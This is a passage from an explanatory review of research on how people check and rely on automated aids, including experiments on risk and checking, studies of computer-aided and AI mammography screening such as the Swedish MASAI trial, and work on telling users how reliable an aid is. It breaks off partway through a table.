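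The interaction between story and verdict is easier to explain. Students may have checked more mainly after "no target" because the word "cancer" made a miss feel worse. If a miss felt three times as bad as the points implied, a perfect check after "no target" from an aid with an NPV of 80% would be worth 12 points instead of 4 to a student with no other information. A check after "target" would be worth the same as before. But students who used the neutral aid did not check more under high risk, even though it had the same NPV as the false-alarm-prone aid. Stronger aversion to misses also cannot explain why students with the false-alarm-prone aid checked more of its "target" verdicts.

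Wiczorek and Meyer thought students checked often after "no target" because they wanted to avoid misses. They found the same preference in the tissue task, where neither answer was supposed to be worse, and suggested that the images still made students think of a missed target. Another possible explanation is that a student who has seen the 3 knows the answer, but one who hasn't may not have looked at every digit in a second. That student would have reason to look again even if both errors felt equally bad.

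The experiment is some evidence that a story can change how often people check, but weak evidence about which aids or verdicts it affects. The two versions also differed in their colors, labels and name for the aid, and the paper reports no ratings of how risky the students thought the task was. It reports how often they checked but not how accurate they were, so it is unclear whether the extra checks were worthwhile.

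### Money and time at stake

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), written for the US Air Force, reports an experiment with real money at stake. The 30 participants each received $50 and would lose either $10 or $40 if they scored below a set standard. In a seven-minute simulation, each participant used four drones to stop enemies from reaching a restricted area, while an automated partner used four others to defend a neighboring zone, where the participant could intervene.

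Participants intervened more often when they could lose $40, and fewer enemies got through, but their scores were not significantly higher. The scoring system helps explain this. A high-value enemy in the partner's zone was worth 50 points if the partner destroyed it, 30 if the participant did, and minus 30 if it got through. If interventions always succeeded and took no attention from the participant's own zone, they would raise the expected score only when the partner had more than a 25% chance of failing, for both high-value and low-value enemies. Participants who intervened too readily could therefore stop more enemies without earning more points.

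Shaw concluded that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high and give themselves unnecessary work. That is possible, but more enemies got through in the partner's zone than in the participants' own, so some interventions were probably useful. The amount of money at stake did not change the 25% threshold, but it did make effort more worthwhile, so people who had been willing to let a few enemies through to save effort had good reason to intervene more. Shaw also gives no test statistics for these comparisons. Taking over from an automated partner also differs from checking its verdict, because it replaces the partner's action even when that action would have been right.

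Satterfield's dissertation from the same university, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, also compared low and high risk for people working with an automated teammate. The evidence that trust fell as risk rose was mixed, but people clearly trusted the automation less after it had failed during training.

An experiment at Old Dominion University came closer to measuring checks, because the researchers recorded where people looked. Forty participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while monitoring four engine gauges with the help of an automated warning system. In each 20-minute block, the system gave 14 true warnings and 6 false ones, a PPV of 70%, and missed nothing. The researchers told one group that its members would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, but did not carry out the threat. That group rated the risk at 44 on a scale from 5 to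 60, compared with 30 for the others.

The threat clearly made the task feel riskier, but data from the 38 participants in the analysis gave no good evidence that it made them look at the gauges more. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and one without it. A value of 1 favors neither model, and the researchers looked for at least 3. For time spent looking at the gauges, no Bayes factor exceeded about 1.1, but none was much below a third, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate effect.

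Even an ideal participant might not have checked more, because the threat applied to performance on both tasks. It made the consequences of glancing away from the joystick more serious, as well as those of an error on the gauges, as in the last row of the first table. Payoffs that raise the penalty for errors on only one task would better test whether people check more when those errors matter more.

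Making one kind of error more serious can also change which verdicts are useful. In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder and colleagues gave people AI recommendations in a betting task whose payoffs rewarded risk-taking. More reliable recommendations increased accuracy, sensitivity and reliance in the narrow sense, but not compliance, and they helped mainly by showing people when not to bet. This makes sense if people would usually have bet anyway, because only advice to pass could change what they did. The researchers varied the AI's reliability but not the payoffs, so the experiment does not show how people would have responded to lower stakes.

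### Virtual heights

The strongest evidence that risk affects checking comes from research in virtual reality. Hösterey's doctoral dissertation describes a testbed in which people do a task at different virtual heights and may experience a fall if they make a mistake. In the testbed's first study with automated aids, researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin analyzed data from 65 participants who repaired equipment on an imaginary planet.

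Participants had to walk across a ramp, either half a meter or 70 meters above the ground, to reach the equipment. Six of seven possible atmospheric conditions could damage the ramp unless participants first applied the right coating. They could diagnose the condition by calling up readings such as temperature and radiation. If they chose wrongly and did not turn back in time, the ramp broke and they fell for a second and a half before the display went white.

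One group's aid gave the complete diagnosis and the coating to apply. The other group's aid only narrowed the six harmful conditions to three, so these participants still needed readings to finish the diagnosis. Both aids were always right. The researchers did not tell participants this, but said that the aid was very reliable and that they should always verify its diagnosis. Each person completed 16 trials at each height, in alternating blocks of four.

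Participants checked more at 70 meters than at half a meter, as measured by the share of the necessary readings they called up (F(1,63) = 7.32, p < 0.01). Almost all of this difference came from the group with the complete diagnosis, and the interaction between height and aid was significant (F(1,63) = 4.17, p < 0.05). This group also checked less as the session went on, but the decline was much smaller at 70 meters. The other group's checking hardly changed, as one would expect, since those participants could not do the task without the readings.

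Participants with the complete diagnosis checked less than the other group at both heights, by 0.94 standard deviations near the ground and by 0.69 at 70 meters. Their time per trial rose from 38.7 seconds near the ground to 42.6 at 70 meters, while the other group's rose from 54.2 to 55.9. These times include the walk across the ramp, so some of the increase may reflect more careful walking rather than more checking. A separate measure of the time before participants acted on a diagnosis showed a similar pattern, but the interaction between group and height just missed significance (p = 0.051).

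The aid was always right, so checking the complete diagnosis never prevented an error, but participants could not know that. After 32 correct diagnoses in a row, an error rate of up to about 9% would still be plausible. If a fall from 70 meters feels much worse than one from half a meter, it is reasonable to keep checking at the greater height after giving up most checks near the ground. The result therefore fits the idea that a check is worth more when an error would do more harm.

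Participants' stated trust did not differ between the two heights. This is also sensible, because height changed the consequences of an error but not the aid's accuracy. A person can trust an aid equally in both cases and still want more certainty when an error would be worse. From the trust ratings alone, risk would have appeared to make no difference.

Several features of the experiment make the effect's size uncertain. Everyone worked at both heights and was told to verify the diagnosis, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected more care at the greater height. The researchers also excluded three people who never checked, although never checking is the most extreme form of the behavior they wanted to study. Participants' ratings of risk fell during the session, particularly for the 70-meter trials. People who work at a real height every day may become even more used to it,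 and the experiment was too short to show whether they would also check less.

The experiment also does not separate personal danger from how bad an error is. A fall happened to the participant, but it was also a worse outcome than a low score. Researchers could isolate personal danger by comparing a fall by the participant with an equally serious fall by someone else, and asking people how bad each would be. If people rated the two as equally bad but checked more to protect themselves, the value of a check would not explain the difference.

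### When the dangerous event becomes more likely

People should not make more checks of every kind when danger is more probable. In the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, although the researchers described the result as a change in the alarm's reliability. When students could check without an extra task, they mostly checked alarms if 5% to 54% of the containers were faulty, and mostly obeyed them without checking if 81% were. They checked no green lights when 5% of the containers were faulty, and about 40% of green lights when 18% of the containers were faulty.

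A total count of checks could hide such a shift. If someone makes ten fewer checks after alarms and ten more during silence, the total stays the same even though the response to risk is large. Researchers who raise the probability of danger in an experiment need to report the two kinds of check separately.

Stories about danger often change both how likely people think harm is and how severe they think it would be. A soldier who hears that a road is "high risk" may conclude that attacks are frequent, that they are deadly, or both. Unless researchers ask people what they concluded, they cannot tell which prediction to compare the results with. The cancer story is in principle ambiguous in the same way, but half the images those students saw were targets whichever story they were told, and they had 160 trials to learn how often a 3 appeared.

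### Does risk make trust matter more?

Some researchers argue that trust affects behavior only when a person has something to lose. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* tested this idea with 88 people who flew a simulated aircraft and responded to a warning system that was 90% or 60% reliable. The high-risk group heard that poor performance would lengthen the session. The paper came from Chancey's (2016) dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, which measured trust in what the system did, how it worked and why its designers had made it.

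In the high-risk group, false alarms appeared to reduce compliance by lowering trust in the system's purpose, and narrow reliance by lowering trust in how it worked. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports no such indirect effects in the low-risk group. Each risk group had 44 people, and only some of them used the false-alarm-prone system, so these estimates are imprecise. The effects could also be significant in only one group by chance, even if the true effects are similar in both. The results concern why people follow a warning system, not how often they check it.

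Hösterey found a similar pattern in a later experiment with virtual heights. Of the trust measures tested, only one, a single question, linked the aid's reliability to people's behavior, and only under risk. Testing several measures makes it more likely that one will show such a link by chance. Hösterey concluded that trust ratings can predict behavior only when there is risk, and that even then they are a limited substitute for observing it.

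Real stakes do not always make trust matter. In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) paid 56 people €7 plus up to €8 for good performance in a version of the chemical-plant task where they could not check alarms. How often people responded to alarms correlated 0.65 with their estimates of the PPV, but only 0.35 with their trust. Estimates and trust correlated 0.30 with each other. From these figures, changes in trust could account for only about 0.05 of the 0.65 correlation, and the researchers found no significant role for trust.

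Their participants may have understood "trust" as predictability. Average trust was lowest when half the alarms were true and higher when either 10% or 90% were. Someone who knows that nearly all alarms are false can be quite sure how to respond, and might report that certainty as trust while ignoring every alarm. Participants in this experiment could gain a few euros, while those in Chancey's high-risk group could lose some time. It is hard to see why only one of these should count as risk, so the difference in results may be due more to chance or to how each experiment measured trust.

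The evidence on how risk affects trust itself is also mixed. In the Old Dominion eye-tracking experiment, the high-risk group rated its trust in the system's performance higher than the low-risk group did when the joystick task was harder (48.5 compared with 42.8), but slightly lower when it was easier (45.2 compared with 46.3). The researchers wrote that risk increased trust, but their own analysis slightly favored no overall difference.

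For *In Automation We Trust?*, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016) asked 126 students to choose a safe route for a military convoy. A map showing past bomb attacks favored one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more (β = 0.23, p = 0.004), which corresponds to roughly 5% of the differences in trust. Perceived risk did not predict trust in the map. The researchers did not vary the risk, and they measured perceived risk with a single question after the choice. By then, students who had found the officer convincing might also have come to see the roads as more dangerous.

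Lyons and Stokes had earlier run the same kind of task with 40 people and found that they relied more on the automated map when risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues questioned whether the human adviser in that experiment was consistent. Under high risk, he also gave advice that went against the record of earlier attacks, without explaining why. People could have preferred the map because it gave them evidence, regardless of what they thought of machines in general.

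*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which varied risk directly. The review reports that in that experiment, *Trusting under risk* (Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler, 2024), trust in AI fell relative to trust in a human adviser when risk was high, but people's reliance changed less than their stated trust.

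This is the reverse of the virtual-height result, in which behavior changed but stated trust did not. But the two questions differ. Someone choosing between a person and an AI may consider who would take responsibility for a serious mistake, while someone alone on a ramp with one aid only has to decide whether another reading is worth the effort.

### When a check takes too long

In nearly all of these experiments, the penalty for checking was the same at high risk as at low risk. The students always lost 2 points for a second look, and the virtual ramp could not break while people stood in the capsule and studied the readings. But a Patriot crew has about a minute to decide, and a real missile keeps approaching while they check.

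Suppose half of all alarms are true, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 5. Checking reveals whether an alarm is true, but a real threat has a 10% chance of doing its full harm before the check is finished. On average, checking prevents 0.5 units of harm from false alarms and adds 0.25 through delay, so it is worthwhile. If a miss does 25 units of harm, the harm from delay rises to 1.25 and the person should act on the alarm at once. The two options are equal when a miss does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm. A person who checks less as the danger grows may therefore be responding correctly, and an experiment without a deadline cannot show whether people recognize when to stop checking.

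## How do doctors respond to the errors of aids that read medical images?

A radiologist who screens mammograms can nearly always look again, because the image stays on the screen and a few more seconds do the patient no harm. But the second look is at the same image, and almost none of the images show cancer. *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2007) reports that, for 429,345 US mammograms, doctors diagnosed breast cancer within a year of screening in 2,351 women, or about one for every 183 mammograms. When cancer is this rare, most of an aid's marks are false even if the aid is good.

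Missing a cancer is usually much worse than recalling a healthy woman for further tests, because the cancer can grow and spread before anyone finds it. False recalls affect many more women, however, and also do harm, such as the anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures that Eisemann and colleagues mention.

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false recall, 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, and an aid has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. In the two-criterion model, a radiologist working alone should recall a woman if the evidence in her image is at least 1.7 to 1 in favor of cancer. If the aid marks the image, the radiologist should recall her unless the evidence is more than about 5 to 1 against cancer. If the aid does not mark it, the radiologist should recall her only if the evidence is at least about 15 to 1 in favor. Even an ideal user will therefore miss some cancers that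 they would have caught without the aid, so such a miss does not prove that a radiologist relies too much on the aid.

### Early computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms in 1998. The software marked regions that might be cancer, and the radiologist was supposed to read the films as usual before looking at the marks. It was meant to keep radiologists from overlooking something, not to help them judge what they had seen. One widely used product, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers but placed an average of 2.06 marks on each case. Even if it had marked every cancer in both views of the breast, more than 99% of its marks in screening would have been false.

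In a British trial, 50 radiologists, trained radiographers and breast clinicians read 180 cases with and without ImageChecker. The software's marks had no significant effect on the readers' average sensitivity or specificity. But the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers responded to its misses. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. The set included 30 cancers. The software had left 9 of these unmarked and had marked 11 only in the wrong place. Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with the marks, and 19 other readers later saw them without.

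| Correct decisions | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no mark | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference was for unmarked cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues suggested that readers took the absence of marks as a sign that a case was normal. Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. When the researchers left out six that experienced readers considered undetectable, the figures for the rest were 33% with the software and 54% without it.

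But the readers who had the software were also less likely to recall healthy women and women whose cancers it had correctly marked. Their criterion for recall, calculated from the pooled figures, was 0.54 higher than the other group's on unmarked cases and 0.30 higher on marked ones. If they had simply followed the software, their criterion should have been lower on marked cases. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. If one group was generally stricter about recalling women, that could explain about half of the apparent effect of the software leaving a case unmarked.

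Another analysis avoids this problem by comparing the same readers with and without CAD. In the original trial, readers who had been unsure about a healthy case without CAD tended to move closer to "no recall" when they had it. This is better evidence that readers were reassured when CAD marked nothing, and in these cases they were right to be.

The software may also have made readers stricter about whom they recall. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) explains this by the limited number of recalls a screening service can handle. Readers who expect the marks to prompt additional recalls may demand stronger evidence before they recall anyone on their own judgment. They could then miss unmarked cancers even if they searched every image carefully and distrusted the software, so telling them to be more vigilant might not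 help.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the original trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher. The six most discriminating readers' rate for the 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 points lower (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

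The second result needs caution, because the researchers chose the groups after looking at the data and ranked readers by their unaided results. Some of the top six had probably been lucky in that session and would have done worse in another, with or without CAD. The six readers' detection of difficult cancers fell from 40% to about 26%, close to the 29% that the other readers had achieved without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this regression toward the mean did not significantly influence the result, but their test was weak.

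### CAD in routine screening

The largest evaluations of CAD in practice were disappointing. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) studied 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false recalls for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, but detection of invasive cancer did not clearly improve.

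In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a comparison of about 496,000 US mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. The study did not assign CAD at random, but it is large enough to make a substantial benefit unlikely as US radiologists were using it.

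In Fenton's study, CAD was followed by more recalls, whereas Alberdi's readers made fewer. Both results are possible because readers are more likely to recall a patient when the software marks something and less likely when it doesn't. The net effect depends on how many cases the software marks, how readers interpret the marks, and how many recalls are acceptable in the screening program.

CAD looked better as a substitute for a second reader. Many European programs have two people read every mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes an English trial in which 31,057 women had their mammograms read by two people, by one person with CAD, or in both ways. Among women whose mammograms were read both ways, two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198, but the reader with CAD recalled slightly more women.

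### Planted errors

Newer aids use deep learning, in which software learns from large numbers of labeled images instead of following rules that programmers write. These aids make fewer errors, so researchers studying how doctors respond to errors often plant them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

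| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The last column is calculated for the set of 40, where always copying the AI would have been right 70% of the time. Radiologists with low or moderate experience did worse than that. They followed many wrong suggestions, but they also gave the wrong category in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. Telling them to trust the AI less would have addressed only the first problem.

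The figures compare different mammograms, and nobody read any of them without a suggestion, so radiologists might have chosen the wrong category for some of the 12 cases anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, nevertheless describes the figures as a fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong. An error of one BI-RADS category also does not always change what happens to the patient. The direction of the error mattered for less experienced radiologists, who were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

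Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, included readings without AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers invented the AI results and made 12 of them wrong (four misses and eight false alarms). They analyzed the readings of only five radiologists, because the sixth had suspected the study's real purpose.

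Both kinds of planted error changed the radiologists' decisions. For the four cancers that the AI called normal, their miss rate was 2.7% without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% in the three sessions with it. For the eight healthy patients that the AI called abnormal, their false-alarm rate was 51.4% without AI and between 80.5% and 86.0% with it. The rise in percentage points was similar or somewhat larger for false alarms, but the researchers had evidently chosen healthy images that already looked suspicious. Measured in odds, the AI's misses had the larger effect. That comparison is uncertain, because each session had only 20 decisions on the missed cancers.

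Following the AI was generally sensible in this experiment. Its "abnormal" verdicts were right 84% of the time and its "normal" verdicts 90%, and the radiologists became more accurate on the cases where it was right. The experiment shows that wrong verdicts caused errors, but it doesn't show that the radiologists gave the verdicts too much weight overall.

Radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers when the AI drew a box around the suspicious region in images it called abnormal (20.7%) than when it didn't (33.0%). The four cancers had no box, so Bernstein and colleagues suggested that boxes on other images saved radiologists effort, leaving them more able to search the images without boxes. Practice may also explain the difference, since the session with boxes always came last.

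### More recent reader studies

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a real commercial AI system. The set included unusually many of the system's errors, with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

For the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Surprisingly, their specificity on the healthy cases it had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39%. Readers became less likely to recall both kinds of case. A possible reason is that the system displayed every region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so a mark with a low score could reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a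 healthy case with three marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did so with it. Readers may also have been stricter about what they recalled in the second session, which was always the one with AI.

Eye tracking modestly supports the idea that readers searched less. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with it and 0.47 without it. This difference is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so many readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The researchers recommended that developers reduce misses without adding marks, which would require software with better sensitivity (d′), not just a lower threshold.

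AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment that comes close to testing whether the timing of the advice matters. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the altered ratings in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw the advice first. They changed a correct answer to match the altered rating in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw the advice after giving their own answer.

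Recording a first answer therefore did not fully protect these radiologists from bad advice. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first may include cases where a radiologist would have made the same error alone, while the second counts only switches from right to wrong. Both fell by about half when the AI also displayed a heatmap of the regions that had influenced its rating. But the session with heatmaps came last, after the radiologists had read the same images twice.

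Two studies suggest that the effect of an aid's errors depends on what readers have to decide. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested radiology residents with wrong estimates of cancer risk. Residents changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had put in the right BI-RADS category. A study that recorded only the category would have missed these changes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader saw a first opinion from either an AI or a person. The odds that the second reader corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because it gave more false alarms. Readers may have found those easier to correct than a colleague's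 errors, so the higher odds of correction do not prove that they were more skeptical of software.

These experiments each used a fixed set of AI verdicts, so they do not show how readers would respond if the false-alarm rate changed. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists only that the AI's "area under the curve" was above 0.85. This area is the probability that the AI gives a randomly chosen image with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It does not depend on the score at which the AI flags an image, so the radiologists could not have used it to work out how often to expect a false alarm.

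### A randomized trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence on AI in actual screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (7.2% of the total). The software also flagged the highest 1.2% as "extra high risk", and radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

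Radiologists could see the score from the start. For examinations with a score of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious regions but hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The researchers intended the scores to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more cautious about recalling women at low risk and less likely to dismiss findings in women at high risk. Under the two-criterion model, radiologists should make both of these changes.

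*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results after two years of follow-up. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screenings, after a screening has found nothing. The counts of these cancers are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

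| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only seven more false recalls, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial met its aim of showing that the interval cancer rate was not meaningfully worse with AI.

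The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% overstates how many dangerous misses the AI prevented. If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Even the most favorable end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 33 fewer. Radiologists would therefore probably have found most of the additional cancers at a later screening, unless those cancers were ones that might never have caused symptoms. Chance could also have put more women with cancer in the AI group. Finding a cancer one screening earlier can still be valuable, and many of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

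The radiologists used their own judgment when the AI flagged a woman as extra high risk. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. This helps explain why false recalls did not increase.

### Why the trial and the experiments can both be right

A reader who trusts an aid too much when it marks nothing can still find more cancers with the aid than without it. The next table shows this with invented figures for an aid that marks 90% of cancers. Compared with reading alone, readers in this example find more of the cancers the aid marks but only half as many of those it misses.

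| | Cancers | Found without the aid | Found with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the aid | 900 | 684 (76%) | 774 (86%) |
| Not marked | 100 | 50 (50%) | 25 (25%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 734 | 799 |

The totals are close to the Swedish results, although these readers overlook 25 cancers that they would have found without the aid. If readers responded in the same way to an aid that missed more than about 29% of cancers, it would do more harm than good. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in Taib and colleagues' test set, and the software missed 67% in Alberdi and colleagues' set. Researchers chose these sets to study errors, so the sets can show how readers respond to a miss but can't be used to estimate how much an aid helps overall.

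Correct AI feedback can raise accuracy more than incorrect feedback lowers it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the accuracy of people interpreting X-rays rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. If these effects stayed the same, an AI that was right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by about 11.6 points.

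The trial cannot show how often radiologists depended too much on the AI, because nobody recorded what the same radiologist would have decided about the same image without it. It also cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the second reading. Hiding the marks until the end may have encouraged radiologists to search for themselves, but they could see the score from the beginning, and a low score could have had the same effect as an absence of marks.

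An aid that improves results on average can also make them worse for some patients. The 2009 paper by Alberdi's group warned that an aid may transfer risk from one group of patients to another. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found more cancers overall with AI, but they found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram (31 with AI and 40 without it). The difference in lobular cancers could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to settle it.

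### Do expertise, incentives and rare cancers change the picture?

Experience seems to protect radiologists better against an aid's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, experienced radiologists were also less swayed than inexperienced ones when the aid wrongly suggested a more suspicious category. But the AI's misses strongly affected Taib and colleagues' readers, who also had long experience.

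This makes sense, because an expert can examine and reject a false mark but has nothing in particular to examine when the aid marks nothing. It is only a plausible hypothesis, though, because the comparison is across different tasks and very small groups. The aneurysm study had only three readers at each level of experience. In the Milan experiment, even the most experienced radiologists followed 30% of the altered ratings that they saw first, compared with 42% for the least experienced.

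Real incentives could make radiologists rely on an aid either less or more. In a news item from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers recommended that radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability might make them check more carefully, but it might also make disagreeing with the AI feel risky. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. Radiologists accepted 86.0% of the false alarms when the results stayed on file and 80.5% when they did not. The difference is only about two decisions in 40, and no actual patient or lawsuit was involved, but it suggests that accountability does not necessarily make people less reliant on an aid.

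The rarity of cancer makes a larger difference, especially to false alarms. Three AI systems in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) gave 65 to 147 false marks per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the human first readers. If radiologists had accepted four out of five false marks, as they did in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, false recalls would have risen greatly. The Swedish radiologists avoided any such increase. Their images were less suspicious overall, and they knew that nearly all the women were healthy. Experiments in which half the patients have cancer therefore probably exaggerate how often radiologists accept false alarms.

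These experiments may not exaggerate how much doctors rely on an aid when it marks nothing. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. Removing half of the examinations as low risk would still leave cancer rare, raising the share with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. A Swedish radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 34 women who have cancer or will develop it before the next screening. An aid that misses 10% of these cancers would give the radiologist three or four chances a year to learn that it can miss cancer, and some of those cancers would be invisible to anyone. Taib and colleagues' readers had 14 such chances in a set of 60.

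Researchers could measure the effect in routine screening if, in a random share of examinations, radiologists recorded a first decision before seeing the AI's output. To collect 100 cancers that such an aid had missed, they would need about 150,000 women, nearly three times as many as had AI-supported screening in the Swedish trial.

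## Does telling people how reliable the aid is improve their decisions?

A radiologist who sees only three or four cancers a year that the aid has missed will learn little from experience about how often it misses them. Developers and employers can try to supply that knowledge. Stating the aid's overall reliability should help people decide whether to depend on it, and stating its PPV and NPV should help them respond differently when it signals and when it doesn't. A likelihood alarm grades each verdict by the strength of the evidence, for example as "danger", "warning", "possibly safe" or "safe", so that people can choose which cases to check. Trainers can also let people experience the aid's failures, so that a long run of correct verdicts does not lead them to stop checking.

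Knowing how reliable an aid is can help people use it, but doesn't ensure that they use it well. Wang and colleagues' participants relied on a combat identification aid more appropriately when they knew its reliability. But Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew that their aid was right 93% of the time and still did worse than the aid alone.

### Which figure should people get?

Researchers have told participants different statistics about an aid's reliability. In an experiment by Walliser and colleagues, people who knew what share of targets their drones identified correctly used the drones more appropriately and performed better. Bagheri and Jamieson told people an aid's approximate hit rate ("slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%") and found no benefit, but their only comparison was with an earlier study whose participants were given no figure.

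*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested whether the choice of statistic matters. Sixty students at the University of Michigan used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor centered while an aid warned of threats (people) in drone photos. They had to leave the tracking display to look at the photos. Each trial lasted 10 seconds and was worth up to 10 points for tracking and 5 for detection. Each student completed 50 trials with a weaker aid and 50 with a stronger one. Threats appeared in 30% of trials, but the students did not know this.

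One group of 20 students learned each aid's overall reliability, another its PPV and NPV, and a third its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (one minus the false-alarm rate). The researchers had students calculate their group's statistics from an example until they got them right, and kept the aid's figures on the screen throughout. The table compares these figures with how often students followed the aid without looking at the photos.

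| | Overall reliability | PPV and NPV | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker aid** | | | |
| Figure for alarms | 74% | 54% | 87% |
| Alarms followed unchecked | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Figure for silence | 74% | 92% | 69% |
| Silences followed unchecked | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Total score per trial | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| **Stronger aid** | | | |
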